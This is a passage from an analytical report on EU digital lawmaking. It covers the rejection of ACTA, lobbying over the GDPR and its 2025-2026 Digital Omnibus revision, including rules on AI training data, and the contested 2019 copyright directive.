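Some MEPs wanted to show that Parliament had real power over trade agreements, which it had gained under the Lisbon Treaty in December 2009. After the vote, the Socialist leader Hannes Swoboda said the Commission and Council now knew that "they have to reckon with the Parliament" (Agence Europe, *ACTA is dead and buried in Europe*, 2012). Crespy and Parks give this motive some weight, partly because they believe ACTA was the first treaty to reach Parliament under the new rules. But in February 2010 Parliament had already refused consent to the SWIFT agreement, which would have given US investigators access to European bank-transfer data. ACTA was the first *trade* agreement Parliament rejected under the new rules, according to its official record of the vote, *Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement (ACTA)* (2012). Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Democracy Needs Attention*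 cites both cases as signs of what Lisbon had changed.

Parliament had the power to reject ACTA both in 2010, when it supported the agreement, and in 2012, when it voted it down, so that power can't explain the change. MEPs' wish to use it probably made them more willing to say no once the public gave them a reason. The retreat of several governments probably did too, since MEPs were no longer defying a united Council.

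Engström suspects that the Liberals had an electoral motive. The German Free Democrats, an important part of their group, were doing badly in the polls, while the German Pirate Party had entered four state parliaments and was polling at 7–8%. He thinks the group's leaders hoped to recruit future Pirate MEPs from Germany. This is a Pirate politician's guess about rivals' private motives, so it needs better evidence. The broader idea that copyright could win votes has independent support. *Enforcement vs. access*, an article on intellectual property online, cites Pirate gains in Sweden and in German regional elections as evidence that the issue reached beyond a small group of activists.

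The Liberals could not have saved ACTA on their own. Engström puts the group at about 85 MEPs. Even if all of them voted no, switching their votes to yes and adding every abstainer would still have left the treaty losing by 393 to 289. They mattered more in committee, where the margin was sometimes only a few votes. The Socialists had more votes, and Engström credits the rallies and emails with changing their position.

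Secrecy was a long-standing grievance that helped campaigners make their case. Fortune's *How social media killed ACTA* (2012) says that protests erupted once details came out, particularly about the secret talks. But the leaks started in 2008, and the final text had been public for months by the time of the mass protests. Secrecy alone had not stopped the 2010 endorsement, but it became much more damaging in 2012, when people who had just heard of ACTA learned that companies had seen drafts their own parliaments had not.

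Corporate Europe Observatory's *Pro-ACTA lobbies fail on transparency* reports that a coalition of 75 industry groups, mainly from sectors such as music, publishing and film, pressed MEPs to approve the treaty. JETRO (2012), Japan's trade promotion agency, lists a joint appeal from 22 associations and a letter from the employers' federation BusinessEurope headed "MEPs should not rush to reject ACTA". There is little sign of a comparable effort to persuade the public. One reason may be, as Eliasson (2015) argues in *The Transatlantic Trade and Investment Partnership*, that companies selling to consumers fear boycotts if they take an unpopular side, so they leave the work to trade associations.

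Better preparation might have saved some votes, but the treaty text was fixed, so business had no concession to offer the public. Its methods had also worked well until January 2012, producing a signed treaty and a favourable resolution.

### Did opponents describe the treaty fairly?

Supporters said that ACTA would change nothing for Europeans. EU officials presented it as a way to export the EU's strong copyright protection to countries with weaker rules, according to the Associated Press' *EU Parliament rejects ACTA anti-piracy treaty* (2012). In DW's *Matter closed* (2012), the German conservative MEP Daniel Caspary said that piracy costs tens of thousands of European jobs and that fake products endanger consumers' health. He complained that opponents had relied on leaked drafts and spread claims with no basis in the final text, though he admitted his own side could have informed people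 better.

He had a point. The petition by the campaign group Avaaz, which had 2.8 million signatures by June, warned that ACTA would let private interests "police everything that we do online" and impose prison sentences. That description fits the 2010 draft better than the final treaty, whose compulsory criminal penalties were aimed at commercial activity. Bryan Mercurio, a law professor quoted in Managing IP's *ACTA*, said many critics had failed to grasp how permissive the treaty was. EU law also already limited how far governments could go. In November 2011, the Court of Justice ruled in a Belgian case that judges could not order an internet provider to filter all its customers' traffic.

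The supporters' defence also had weaknesses. A treaty can encourage governments to adopt measures even when it makes them optional, and lawyers could reasonably disagree about what "indirect" commercial advantage covered. Martin objected to the final wording, and four other committees also recommended rejection. People had turned to leaked drafts because the negotiators had published no text for years.

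### What the vote did not change

The vote gave campaigners all they had asked for, and industry lost an agreement it had helped to shape. ACTA needed six ratifications to come into force, and only Japan has ratified it.

Rejecting ACTA did not change European copyright law. Earlier directives that had passed with little public attention were still in force, and if supporters were right that ACTA merely restated EU law, rejecting it could not have loosened the rules. Martin said the rejection "was not an anti-intellectual property vote", and Parliament's president, Martin Schulz, said much the same. DW reported on the day of the vote that officials in Brussels were already revising the EU's directive on enforcing intellectual property rights, with plans to block websites that broke copyright law.

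Farrand argues that the campaign's simple message, which presented one treaty as a threat to democracy, turned people against ACTA but didn't give them a view on what copyright law should be. In May 2013, less than a year after the vote, Parliament's resolution on a planned trade agreement with the United States asked for "strong protection" of clearly defined intellectual property rights.

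## Who got what they wanted in the GDPR?

Neither companies nor privacy campaigners got everything they asked for in the GDPR. The Commission proposed it on 25 January 2012, the day before the EU signed ACTA. Unlike ACTA, the GDPR could be amended, and Parliament and the Council spent almost four years on it. Companies faced larger fines than the Commission had proposed, but they also got a looser test for consent and one regulation in place of 28 national laws.

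If the GDPR proposal had failed, the 1995 Data Protection Directive would have stayed in force. Each country had written that directive into its own law, so a company that sold across the EU faced different rules and regulators. Penalties were often small. The British regulator, for example, could fine a company £500,000 at most. Firms that collected a lot of personal data therefore stood to lose from almost any new law, though they would benefit from a single set of rules.

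### Lobbying before the proposal

The Commission consulted the public in 2009 and again in the run-up to its proposal. *The Politics of Datafication* (Hildén, 2019) compares what interest groups asked for with each version of the law. It finds that business groups dominated the consultations, but that the Commission's proposal was closer to civil society's positions.

The clearest sign of outside influence at this stage involved the US government. A draft that leaked in late 2011 set fines of up to 5% of a company's worldwide turnover, and one of its articles barred companies from giving data to foreign courts and authorities without a European regulator's approval. American officials objected, and the published proposal lowered the maximum fine to 2% and omitted the article. The *Financial Times* reported in June 2013 that the Commission had dropped the article under pressure from Washington.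 Other Commission departments also objected to the draft, so American lobbying may not explain every change.

### Nearly 4,000 amendments

The civil liberties committee led Parliament's work on the GDPR, with Jan Philipp Albrecht, a German Green, as rapporteur. His draft report of January 2013 was stricter than the Commission's proposal in several places. MEPs then proposed nearly 4,000 amendments, and four other committees gave opinions. The committee's final report, as published, runs to 624 pages.

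*David and Goliath* (Ruohonen, 2019) draws on earlier research to list companies' usual arguments. They said that self-regulation should be the norm, that people should have to opt out of data collection instead of opting in, that collecting less data was impossible, and that regulators should not use sanctions. The paper also compares the two sides' resources, using the EU's lobbying register. The average business group had only slightly more money and staff than the average civil society group, but business as a whole had far more. The register data are from June 2019, more than three years after the negotiations ended, so these figures are only a rough guide to the balance in 2013.

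In early 2013, German journalists and programmers launched LobbyPlag with the Austrian privacy campaigner Max Schrems to catch MEPs who pasted lobby papers into their amendments. The team searched the amendments for passages from papers that lobbyists had sent to MEPs, and put the two texts side by side so that readers could judge the match. They found wording from Amazon, eBay, the American Chamber of Commerce and privacy NGOs.

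The team also sorted amendments by whether they strengthened or weakened privacy protection, and Ruohonen used its data on 2,179 amendments to compare the political groups. Amendments from the Greens, the Socialists and the Left mostly strengthened protection, while those from the other groups mostly weakened it. The overall split is more reliable than the exact shares, because Schrems and his colleagues wanted strict rules and had to decide which amendments counted as weakening.

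A copied passage proves that an MEP or an assistant had the lobbyist's paper and was willing to use it, but not that the lobbyist changed the MEP's mind. Ruohonen notes that at the amendment stage lobbyists tend to avoid legislators who are known to disagree with them. A conservative MEP who copied from the Chamber of Commerce may have been saving time on an amendment he would have written anyway.

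The method also misses ideas that an assistant rewrote in better English. Most of the amendments, copied or not, disappeared when the political groups merged them into compromises.

Hildén dealt with some of these problems. Like LobbyPlag, he searched for shared wording, using the plagiarism detector WCopyfind. He also took concepts that lobbyists had promoted and traced them through the Commission's, Parliament's and Council's texts to the final regulation. This can show whether an idea survived, even if reworded, but not whether lobbying was the reason.

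### What Snowden changed

In June 2013, Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), gave journalists documents about the agency's mass surveillance. Some described how the NSA obtained data from Google, Facebook, Microsoft and other American companies, several of which were lobbying on the GDPR at the time.

That October, the civil liberties committee approved its version of the law by 49 votes to 1, with 3 abstentions. The full Parliament adopted the same text in March 2014 by 621 votes to 10, with 22 abstentions, according to Hunton's *European Parliament adopts draft General Data Protection Regulation* (2014). MEPs raised the maximum fine to 5% of turnover or €100 million and restored an article on foreign authorities. In a separate resolution on surveillance, Parliament asked the Commission to suspend the decision that let companies send personal data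 freely to the United States.

Researchers disagree about how much of this was due to the Snowden leaks. Rossi (2018) makes the strongest claim, in an article titled *How the Snowden Revelations Saved the EU General Data Protection Regulation*. Hildén finds an effect only in Parliament. In his account, MEPs were highly susceptible to business lobbying until the leaks raised public concern about privacy, and the leaks then let a few determined people push for stronger rules. He found that public attention had no significant effect on the Council.

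*The MNC-Coalition Paradox* (Kalyanpur and Newman, 2019) explains why the leaks hurt some companies more than others. Foreign multinationals often lobby with local firms, which make the coalition look less foreign. The paper argues that this works while few people are paying attention. Once an issue becomes prominent, the foreign members undermine the coalition's legitimacy, and their money and expertise help much less. After June 2013, it was awkward for an MEP to defend an amendment from an American technology company.

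Jančiūtė, who wrote a doctoral thesis on how the GDPR came about, puts more weight on institutions. Since December 2009 the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which includes a right to the protection of personal data, has been legally binding, and Parliament has had equal power with the Council over data protection law. In May 2014 the Court of Justice relied on the Charter when it ruled that people could ask Google to remove certain search results about them. The Commission had proposed a "right to be forgotten" two years earlier, and after the judgment it was much harder for opponents to argue that such a right was unworkable. These conditions would have favoured a strict law even without any leaks.

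The Snowden leaks explain the shift in Parliament's votes better than they explain what was in the text. Albrecht's draft of January 2013 already contained the article on foreign authorities, so Snowden didn't give Parliament the idea. But several of the committees that gave opinions in early 2013 had wanted a weaker law, and by October only one member of the lead committee voted against a strict one. Some conservative MEPs may also have voted for a text they disliked because they expected the Council to soften it.

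Companies were also divided over the GDPR. *Choosing lobbying sides* (Atikcan and Chalmers, 2019) used a new dataset of lobbying on the regulation and found that a firm's main line of business mattered most in whether it supported or opposed the law. Finance and retail companies faced particular costs and tended to lobby against it, but a large and varied group of firms with more lobbying resources supported it. This makes it harder to call the GDPR a defeat for business as a whole. However, a company could easily support the law in principle and still spend years trying to weaken the articles that affected it.

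### The Council catches up

After Parliament's vote, the governments still had no common position. The law firm Pinsent Masons reported that they disagreed especially about the "one-stop shop", under which a company active in several countries would deal mainly with the regulator in the country where it is based. The British government was also worried about the rules on data transfers. Albrecht called delay by the Council "irresponsible".

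National leaders had already had a chance to speed up the law when they met in October 2013, days after the press reported that the NSA had monitored Angela Merkel's phone. Some governments wanted to finish it in 2014, but the summit's conclusions linked it to completing the digital single market "by 2015", which allowed another year of talks. Public anger was then close to its peak, so this outcome fits Hildén's finding. The softer text that ministers agreed on in June 2015 is weaker evidence that salience can't move the Council, because much of the attention had faded by then.

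*Annex to Opinion 3/2015* (2015), a table by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who advises the EU institutions on privacy law, compares the Commission, Parliament and Council versions of the GDPR. The Commission and Parliament wanted consent to be "explicit" and limited data collection to "the minimum necessary" for its purpose. The Council removed the word "explicit" and required only that data be "not excessive". It also let governments keep more specific national rules for their public authorities, and widened an exemption for the police to cover threats to public security.

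Several of the Council's changes restored wording from the 1995 directive, such as "not excessive" and "unambiguous" consent. Companies wanted to keep these rules, but so did ministries that had worked under them for twenty years. Agreement between the Council and business is therefore poor evidence that business persuaded the Council.

The governments did not always side with companies either. Both Parliament and the Council stated that the law covers foreign firms offering goods or services in the EU even if users don't pay, which includes free services such as social networks and search engines. This is consistent with American firms having lost legitimacy, but the Commission had already proposed covering foreign firms in 2012, before the Snowden leaks.

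The European Commission's *Stronger data protection rules for Europe* (2015) presented the Council's position as a success, describing the ministers as "confirming the approach taken in the Commission's proposal back in 2012". That was true of the law's structure, but not of consent or data protection officers. The Commission had been seeking a deal for three years and had good reason to stress agreement.

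### Five provisions from proposal to law

Trilogues began in June 2015 and ended with a deal on 15 December. Parliament approved the result without amendment on 14 April 2016, as its summary, the European Parliament's *Personal data protection* (2016), records. The regulation has applied since 25 May 2018. The negotiators treated the five most contested provisions quite differently:

| Provision | Commission, 2012 | Parliament, 2014 | Council, 2015 | Final law, 2016 |
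|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum fine | €1 million or 2% of worldwide turnover | €100 million or 5% | €1 million or 2% | €20 million or 4% |
| Consent | Explicit | Explicit | Unambiguous; explicit for sensitive data | Unambiguous; explicit for sensitive data |
| Reporting a data breach to the regulator | Within 24 hours where feasible | Without undue delay, presumed to mean within 72 hours | Within 72 hours where feasible, for high-risk breaches only | Within 72 hours where feasible, unless a risk is unlikely |
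| Who must have a data protection officer | Public bodies, firms with 250 or more employees, firms whose core business involves monitoring people | Public bodies, firms that process data on more than 5,000 people a year, firms whose core business involves monitoring or sensitive data | Nobody, unless other EU or national law requires it | Public bodies, firms whose core business involves large-scale monitoring or sensitive data |
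| Orders from foreign courts and authorities to hand over data | No specific article | Invalid without an international agreement; the regulator must approve a transfer and the person must hear of it | No specific article | Invalid without an international agreement, but firms may use the law's other grounds for transfer |

**Fines** were Parliament's biggest gain. The final maximum is 4% of turnover, compared with the 2% the Commission and the Council wanted and the 5% Parliament wanted. Parliament's fixed cash maximum was cut much more, from €100 million to €20 million, but the percentage matters more for the largest companies. For a company with €100 billion in turnover, the limit rose from £500,000 under the old British law to €4 billion. Companies had asked for weaker sanctions but got far stronger ones than in either the old rules or the Commission's proposal.

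Companies that disliked explicit consent did better. Mondaq's *EU Commission proposes new data protection regulation*, an analysis of the 2012 proposal, noted that firms often assumed consent from their general terms and conditions. Explicit consent would have ended this. The final law requires "unambiguous" consent, as the 1995 directive did, but the person must also make a statement or take "a clear affirmative action", so a pre-ticked box isn't enough. For business, this was better than the proposal but slightly worse than the old directive.

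The negotiators took the 72-hour limit for reporting data breaches from the Council's text but rejected its restriction to high-risk cases. Parliament had abandoned the Commission's proposed 24-hour limit, so companies had won that point before the trilogues began. Data protection officers check that an organisation follows the law. The negotiators dropped every threshold for appointing one that was based on the size of the firm or the number of people in its records, so a small hospital may need an officer while a large manufacturer may not.

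Parliament's article on foreign authorities' access to data became Article 48 without its requirements that the regulator approve a transfer and that the person affected be notified. Those who had fought for the article since 2011 got its principle into the text, but American authorities could still receive data if a company found another legal ground for the transfer.

Hildén concludes that the final regulation resembled the Council's position more than Parliament's, and that business interests prevailed in many instances. Parliament seems to have done better on these five provisions, particularly the fines, perhaps because they attracted so much attention. His comparison also covers less famous parts of the law, where the Council could win without much publicity. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2015), its own comparison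 of the three texts, contains a new recital (an introductory paragraph that helps courts interpret a law) stating that data protection is "not an absolute right" and mentioning the freedom to conduct a business. A version of it is now recital 4 of the GDPR. Under another recital, direct marketing may count as a "legitimate interest", which lets a company use data without consent unless the person's rights outweigh its reasons.

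But Parliament also won some less noticed points. The final law limits data to "what is necessary" for the purpose, wording much closer to the Commission's and Parliament's than to the Council's. Dür, Bernhagen and Marshall predicted that the law would be weaker than the proposal. They were right about consent and breaches but wrong about fines.

Large fines are of little use if regulators don't impose them. Many American technology companies have their European base in Ireland, so the Irish regulator leads most of the important cases against them under the GDPR's one-stop shop. The largest GDPR fine up to 2025 was the €1.2 billion that the Irish regulator imposed on Meta in 2023 for sending Europeans' data to the United States. It imposed the fine only after the European Data Protection Board, in which the national regulators sit together, ordered it to. The fine was about 1% of Meta's turnover,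 well below the 4% limit.

### Reopening the GDPR

In May 2025 the Commission proposed to exempt most organisations with fewer than 750 employees from keeping records of how they process data. In November it went further with the Digital Omnibus, a package of proposed changes to several digital laws. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) reports a promised saving of €5 billion by 2029. Legislators split off the changes to the AI Act and adopted them in 2026, while the talks on data protection continued.

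The most important proposal was a narrower definition of personal data. Suppose a hospital replaces patients' names with codes and sends the records to a research company, which has no means of identifying the patients. Under the proposal, the records could stop being personal data in the company's hands, so the GDPR would no longer protect them there. The Commission also wanted the power to set criteria for when coded, or "pseudonymised", data falls outside the law. Another article would let companies develop and run AI systems with personal data on the basis of legitimate interest.

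The Commission also proposed that companies report only high-risk data breaches, as the Council had wanted in 2015, and have 96 hours to do so. It did not propose lowering the maximum fines.

Companies now wanted a new law and privacy groups were defending the existing one, the reverse of their positions in 2012. The Council, which had been the most sympathetic to business in 2015, gave the privacy groups their first success. Its compromise text of 20 February 2026 deleted the new definition and the Commission's power over pseudonymised data. Agence Europe's *EU Council effectively kills proposed revision of GDPR* treated this as the end of the reform. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed the deletions, which also covered proposed changes to the rules on automated decisions.

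The governments had support from the EU's data protection authorities, whose joint opinion said a definition "should say what personal data is, instead of what it is not", as IAPP's *EU member states leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition* reports. Not all governments agreed. In March 2026 comments in the Council of the EU's *Digital omnibus on GDPR/P2B* (2026), Austria was glad to keep the old definition, while Sweden wanted to keep discussing a new one.

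The D9+ business federations (2026), from eleven countries including Ireland, Spain, Poland and Sweden, wrote to MEPs and governments to say that dropping the two changes was "not a good idea". The Swedish business confederation Svenskt Näringsliv, in *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler*, called it a step in completely the wrong direction. This inside lobbying failed on the definition.

The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026:

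| Issue | Commission, November 2025 | Council, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of personal data | Narrower, depending on who holds the data | Unchanged |
| Pseudonymised data | Commission sets the criteria | New standards in the law, with guidance from data protection authorities |
| AI training and use | Legitimate interest, without consent | Legitimate interest, without consent |
| Cookies | One choice in the browser, which websites must respect | No browser setting, but more cookies that need no consent |

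The Council would also let AI developers train models on sensitive data if they follow certain safeguards, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

AI companies therefore got most of what they needed from the governments, even though business as a whole lost the fight over the definition. noyb's *AI* (2026), a statement by the campaign group Schrems now runs, calls this a "digital expropriation" of Europeans. It argues that companies could use almost all the personal data they have gathered, as long as they do so "in the context of AI". The Council added references to people's right to object and companies' duty to organise compliance, but noyb points out that both would apply anyway.

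The change may be smaller than that in practice. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) notes that AI developers often rely on legitimate interest already, although lawyers dispute whether they may. The new article would settle the dispute in the developers' favour. That would still matter a great deal to a company that has trained its models on millions of people's data, because it would remove the risk of a court ruling against it.

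Rudl (2026) writes in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that the browser setting for cookies was the only part of the package that civil society groups liked. Germany and France opposed it because they feared damage to the European economy, and the Council dropped it, so websites can keep asking users for cookie consent.

Rudl reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position as a whole, while noyb lists Germany among the supporters of the AI article. Both could be right, since a government can support one article and reject the package. Rudl's sources say the German government's complaints included the lack of an impact assessment and details of the cookie rules.

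There is little sign so far of a public reaction like the one in 2013. *Compliance experts warn EU AI proposal could weaken data privacy* (Kitson, 2026) reports a survey in which 64% of 114 senior compliance professionals in Irish finance opposed letting organisations use personal data for AI without consent. The respondents administer the current rules, so their answers are weak evidence of what voters think.

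Others think the Council has changed too little. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (June 2026), written from a free-market perspective, objected that the governments were giving more interpretive power to the regulators whose strict readings had made reform necessary.

Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and the trilogue will follow. If the talks collapse, the GDPR will stay as it is, which privacy groups could accept. AI developers would have more to lose, because they would go back to relying on a legal ground that the courts might still reject.

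## Why did the copyright directive pass despite mass protest?

By most measures, the campaign against the copyright directive was bigger than the one that defeated ACTA. Its petition collected more than five million signatures, compared with 2.8 million for Avaaz's petition against ACTA in 2012. Up to 100,000 people demonstrated in Germany in March 2019, about four times as many as on the main day of action against ACTA. Days later, Parliament adopted the directive by 348 votes to 274. The protesters had delayed the text, won some exceptions and come within five votes of a chance to delete the articles they most disliked.

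### What Articles 11 and 13 would do

When the Commission proposed the directive in September 2016, platforms such as YouTube were not liable for copyrighted material their users uploaded if they removed it when the copyright holder complained. Article 13 (Article 17 in the final text) made platforms liable and required them to use technology that recognises copyrighted works. Such a filter compares each upload with a database of songs, films and pictures. It can detect ten seconds of a song in a video but can't reliably identify a parody, which copyright law may allow. Opponents expected filters to block lawful uploads and called this censorship.

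Article 11, later Article 15, let press publishers charge for the online use of their articles, including the headline and opening lines that Google News displays. Germany and Spain had already tried this. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Copyright Directive* (2018), an account of the lobbying on both sides, reports that Google stopped listing German outlets that had not reached an agreement with it and closed Google News in Spain. Publishers thought an EU-wide right would give them more leverage, but a group of 169 academics saw no sign that it would.

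Article 13 mattered most to record companies and to collecting societies, which gather payments on behalf of artists. They complained of a "value gap" between what platforms earned from music and what they paid for it. Press publishers, above all the German company Axel Springer, cared more about Article 11. Libraries and researchers wanted wider exceptions to copyright. Digital-rights groups such as EDRi wanted to stop filters and to give users the same rights in every member state.

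Google and Facebook opposed both articles, but they were more worried about liability than about filters, which they already used. Google could even have sold its own system, Content ID, to smaller platforms. In late 2018 YouTube's chief executive, Susan Wojcicki, told MEPs that she supported the "goals of Article 13" but that platforms needed "liability protections". Google and EDRi were on the same side for most of the campaign, even though a law that required filters but otherwise protected platforms from liability would have suited Google fairly well and been close to the worst outcome for EDRi.

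### A change of rapporteur

Parliament's first rapporteur, the Maltese conservative Therese Comodini, gave the opponents much of what they wanted. Her March 2017 draft deleted the publishers' right and greatly reduced the need for filters. She then returned to Maltese politics, and her group, the European People's Party (EPP), replaced her with Axel Voss, a German Christian Democrat.

Around that time, Voss met Springer's chief executive, Mathias Döpfner, and Günther Oettinger, the commissioner who had been in charge of the proposal. According to Oettinger's briefing notes, which Corporate Europe Observatory obtained, Döpfner would ask about Comodini's draft, and Oettinger should reply that the Commission still expected MEPs to be as ambitious as it had been.

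The meeting is good evidence that Döpfner had access to Voss, but Voss may not have needed persuading. He already had a reputation for defending publishers, and his party was close to Springer. The EPP's choice of rapporteur probably mattered more than anything Döpfner said to him. Voss restored the publishers' right, and on 20 June 2018 the Legal Affairs Committee approved his text by "a narrow margin", according to Osborne Clarke's *Digital Single Market* (2018).

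### Parliament says no, then yes

Three political groups and 84 MEPs, led by Julia Reda of the German Pirate Party, challenged the committee's mandate, according to Hogan Lovells' *European Parliament votes to reject controversial Copyright Directive proposal* (2018). This forced a vote of the full Parliament on 5 July. Copyright for Creativity (C4C), a coalition of libraries, NGOs and technology firms, gave the public an online tool for emailing MEPs. On 4 and 5 July several language editions of Wikipedia, including Italian, Spanish and Polish, blacked out their pages or displayed protest banners.

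Parliament rejected the mandate, but approved a slightly different text in September. These were the main votes:

| Date | Question | Yes | No | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 July 2018 | Open negotiations on the committee's text? | 278 | 318 | 31 |
| 12 September 2018 | Adopt the EPP's Article 11? | 393 | 279 | not given |
| 12 September 2018 | Adopt the EPP's Article 13? | 366 | 297 | not given |
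| 12 September 2018 | Adopt Parliament's position as a whole? | 438 | 226 | 39 |
| 26 March 2019 | Allow votes on amendments to the final deal? | 312 | 317 | not given |
| 26 March 2019 | Adopt the final deal? | 348 | 274 | 36 |

The July vote was about procedure, so the majority included MEPs who wanted to improve the directive as well as some who wanted to stop it. In *New Opportunities* (2018), the international library federation IFLA welcomed the chance to amend the text but hoped to keep the committee's improvements. Turnout also mattered. Agence Europe's *European Parliament rejects mandate on copyright* notes that 124 MEPs were absent, and quotes an observer who credited the result to the Polish MEPs, all of whom voted no. This is plausible because Poland had 51 MEPs and the margin was 40.

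In September, Voss offered a version of Article 13 that no longer mentioned filters. It still made platforms liable for what their users uploaded, and critics replied that no platform could meet that duty without filters. Between the July vote on the mandate and the September vote on Article 13, votes in favour rose by 88 while votes against fell by only 21. The gain seems to have come more from supporters turning up than from opponents changing sides, although the totals don't identify which MEPs moved.

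Supporters had also fought back over the summer. *Totally Pissed Off by Big Tech Spam* (2018), a post on The Trichordist, a blog for artists, called the September result a "referendum" on the technology companies' tactics. Voss welcomed a majority won "despite the very strong lobbying campaign by the internet giants".

### Robots and "useful idiots"

MEPs received tens of thousands of emails through C4C's tool. Staff for the Swedish Green MEP Max Andersson counted over 3,000 between May and September. A Portuguese Liberal's office complained of receiving thousands a day. The French Liberal Jean-Marie Cavada, who supported the directive, noticed that the tool didn't check senders' email addresses and concluded that robots were writing to him.

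The email tool used by the directive's opponents did not verify senders' identities, which was a real weakness because anyone could have used a false name. But many MEPs wrote back to ask whether the senders were real, and C4C's coordinator, Caroline De Cock, said constituents had forwarded several of these exchanges to her. The collecting society PRS for Music built a similar tool for the directive's supporters that did not even include a return address, and nobody accused it of using bots.

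The more damaging charge was that C4C was a front for Google. In August 2018, the *Frankfurter Allgemeine* newspaper published an article by Volker Rieck, who owns an anti-piracy company, that called the protest "astro-turf", a business campaign disguised as a grassroots one. The suspicion had some basis, since about two-thirds of C4C's money came from the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade body whose members include Google, Facebook and Amazon.

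Corporate Europe Observatory thought the charge far-fetched. C4C published its funders, every member had a veto, and several members, including EDRi and the consumer organisation BEUC, regularly fought the same companies over privacy. The Observatory is itself a campaign group and disclosed that it shared a funder, the Open Society Foundations, with C4C, but readers can check its reasoning against EDRi's public record on privacy. Netopia, a website that spread the claim that Google was behind the whole protest, had support from publishers, record companies and film studios, and was not on the EU's lobbying register.

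The accusation spread well beyond Netopia. A young activist told Reda that MEPs had seen his home-made sign outside Parliament, given him the finger and called him a tool paid by Google. In early 2019 the Commission published a blog post that called the protesters a "mob", then withdrew it. Daniel Caspary, the German conservative who had complained of misleading claims about ACTA, alleged that platforms were paying demonstrators.

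The coalition of companies and citizen groups that opposed the directive fell apart in late 2018, although earlier research had found that such coalitions do particularly well when public attention is high. Heermann (2023), in *The interest group politics of online content regulation*, explains that the directive's supporters used the alliance against its members by calling activists "Silicon Valley's useful idiots". This put citizen groups under pressure to distance themselves from the companies.

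Supporters also described the dispute as Europe defending its culture and "digital sovereignty" against American capitalism. This argument appealed to both the left and the right, and split the Social Democrats, who had sided with citizen groups in earlier copyright debates. Foreign firms had lost legitimacy in a similar way over the GDPR, but this time the loss also harmed the European activists who had worked with them.

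The coalition broke up after the September vote, so its collapse can't explain that result, though the accusations that led to it might. Heermann's *Undermining lobbying coalitions* (2024), the full study, uses process tracing and an analysis of Parliament's debates to show that MEPs used the accusations to justify ignoring the protests. It is less clear that they would have voted differently without the accusations, which would have been just as convenient for MEPs who had already decided to support musicians or publishers.

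### Did Google dominate the lobbying?

Just before the committee vote in June 2018, the trade body UK Music said that Google was behind a €31 million lobbying effort on copyright. It reached this figure by adding the €6 million that Google declared for all its EU lobbying in 2017 to the entire lobbying budgets of every association and think tank it belonged to. Google was also lobbying on tax, competition and terrorist content at the time, and many of those organisations did little or nothing on copyright. The Observatory rejected the figure. Nobody can calculate the true figure, because lobbyists don't have to break down their spending by subject in the EU's register.

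The Observatory instead counted encounters with lobbyists. Commissioners, their close staff and directors-general had declared 765 about copyright since November 2014, over 93% of them with corporate interests. An encounter is one organisation listed in one official's calendar, so a single meeting can count several times.

IFPI, the record industry's international federation, had the most lobbying encounters, with 37. The Federation of European Publishers had 27 and GESAC, which represents collecting societies, had 25. Google was seventh with 22. The only other technology lobby in the top 20 was DIGITALEUROPE, and the only NGO was BEUC. A recount in Techdirt's *Legacy Copyright Industries Lobbying Hard For EU Copyright Directive* (2018) put the copyright industries' share of encounters at over 80% and citizen groups' at 6%. Techdirt opposed the directive, but it counted every unclear case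 as lobbying for technology firms, which works against its own argument.

Supporters of the directive had much more recorded access to the Commission than Google did. The record is thinner for Parliament, where MEPs did not have to publish their meetings. British Conservatives published theirs voluntarily, and the contacts they listed were also mostly publishers and music organisations. The Greens' lists were more balanced, but eight of their top 20 contacts were publishers or collecting societies.

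These counts leave out most of the ways Google could campaign in public. In November 2018, YouTube showed pop-up messages about Article 13 before videos and urged popular video makers to speak out. No record company could reach an audience that size at so little cost. EDiMA, a trade body for platforms, sent vans with slogans around Parliament and served filtered coffee under the motto "Filters for coffee, not the Internet". It also sent MEPs a blacked-out letter that compared filters with military censorship in 1918. One French MEP answered that he now supported Article 13 "more than ever".

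Both industries also lobbied under other names. Google and Facebook worked mostly through trade associations, and GESAC ran a campaign called Europe for Creators that sent MEPs pamphlets without saying who had paid for them. The directive's supporters also had more sympathetic public faces. *Brussels gripped by lobbying war over copyright law* (Zampa, 2018) describes Paul McCartney lobbying for the directive alongside record labels and film studios. News agencies sent MEPs a mock newspaper whose front page showed one of their reporters under sniper fire in Syria, next to an appeal to keep Article 11. In *EU copyright war 'a shame', says big tech lobby* (Pigman, 2018), the head of EDiMA complained that people saw the dispute as creators against big tech, which was how the directive's supporters wanted it seen.

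### Paris and Berlin make a deal

Under the Council's version of Article 13, platforms were liable only if they failed to use the best available filters. Negotiations then stalled in January 2019 because Germany wanted to exempt small platforms and France refused. CREATe's *German non-paper proposes mitigating provisions for article 13* (2019) summarises a German paper, leaked that month, that suggested setting the exemption threshold at €20 million in annual turnover. Publishers, journalists and media associations wrote to Angela Merkel and Emmanuel Macron asking them to end the deadlock.

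France and Germany reached a compromise in early February. DW's *EU states agree on copyright law reform* (2019) reports that a platform would get lighter treatment if it was less than three years old, had a turnover below €10 million and had fewer than 5 million users a month. It would still have to seek licences and remove material on request, but it wouldn't have to stop the same work from reappearing. Agence Europe's *New Franco-German compromise text on copyright* adds that the deal narrowed users' rights, removing an exception for "illustrative purposes". Twenty governments backed the deal on 8 February, and the trilogue finished on 13 February.

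German protests had probably helped to secure the rule for start-ups, though German start-ups wanted it too. But unlike Poland's government over ACTA, Germany's did not change sides. When ministers adopted the directive on 15 April, 19 governments voted in favour. Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Poland, Finland and Sweden voted against, and Belgium, Estonia and Slovenia abstained. TorrentFreak's *EU Council of Ministers Approves Copyright Directive, Including Article 17 (13)* gives the supporters' share of the EU's population as 71.26%. Without Germany, it would have been about 55%, below the 65% required.

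Germany was uneasy about upload filters but voted for the directive because it wanted the other provisions. In its statement on the vote, included in the Council of the European Union's *Draft Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council on copyright* (2019), it acknowledged "widespread criticism from the German public" and said it wanted to make the filters "largely superfluous". In a joint statement in the same document, five of the opposing governments called the text "a step back for the Digital Single Market".

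### Five votes short

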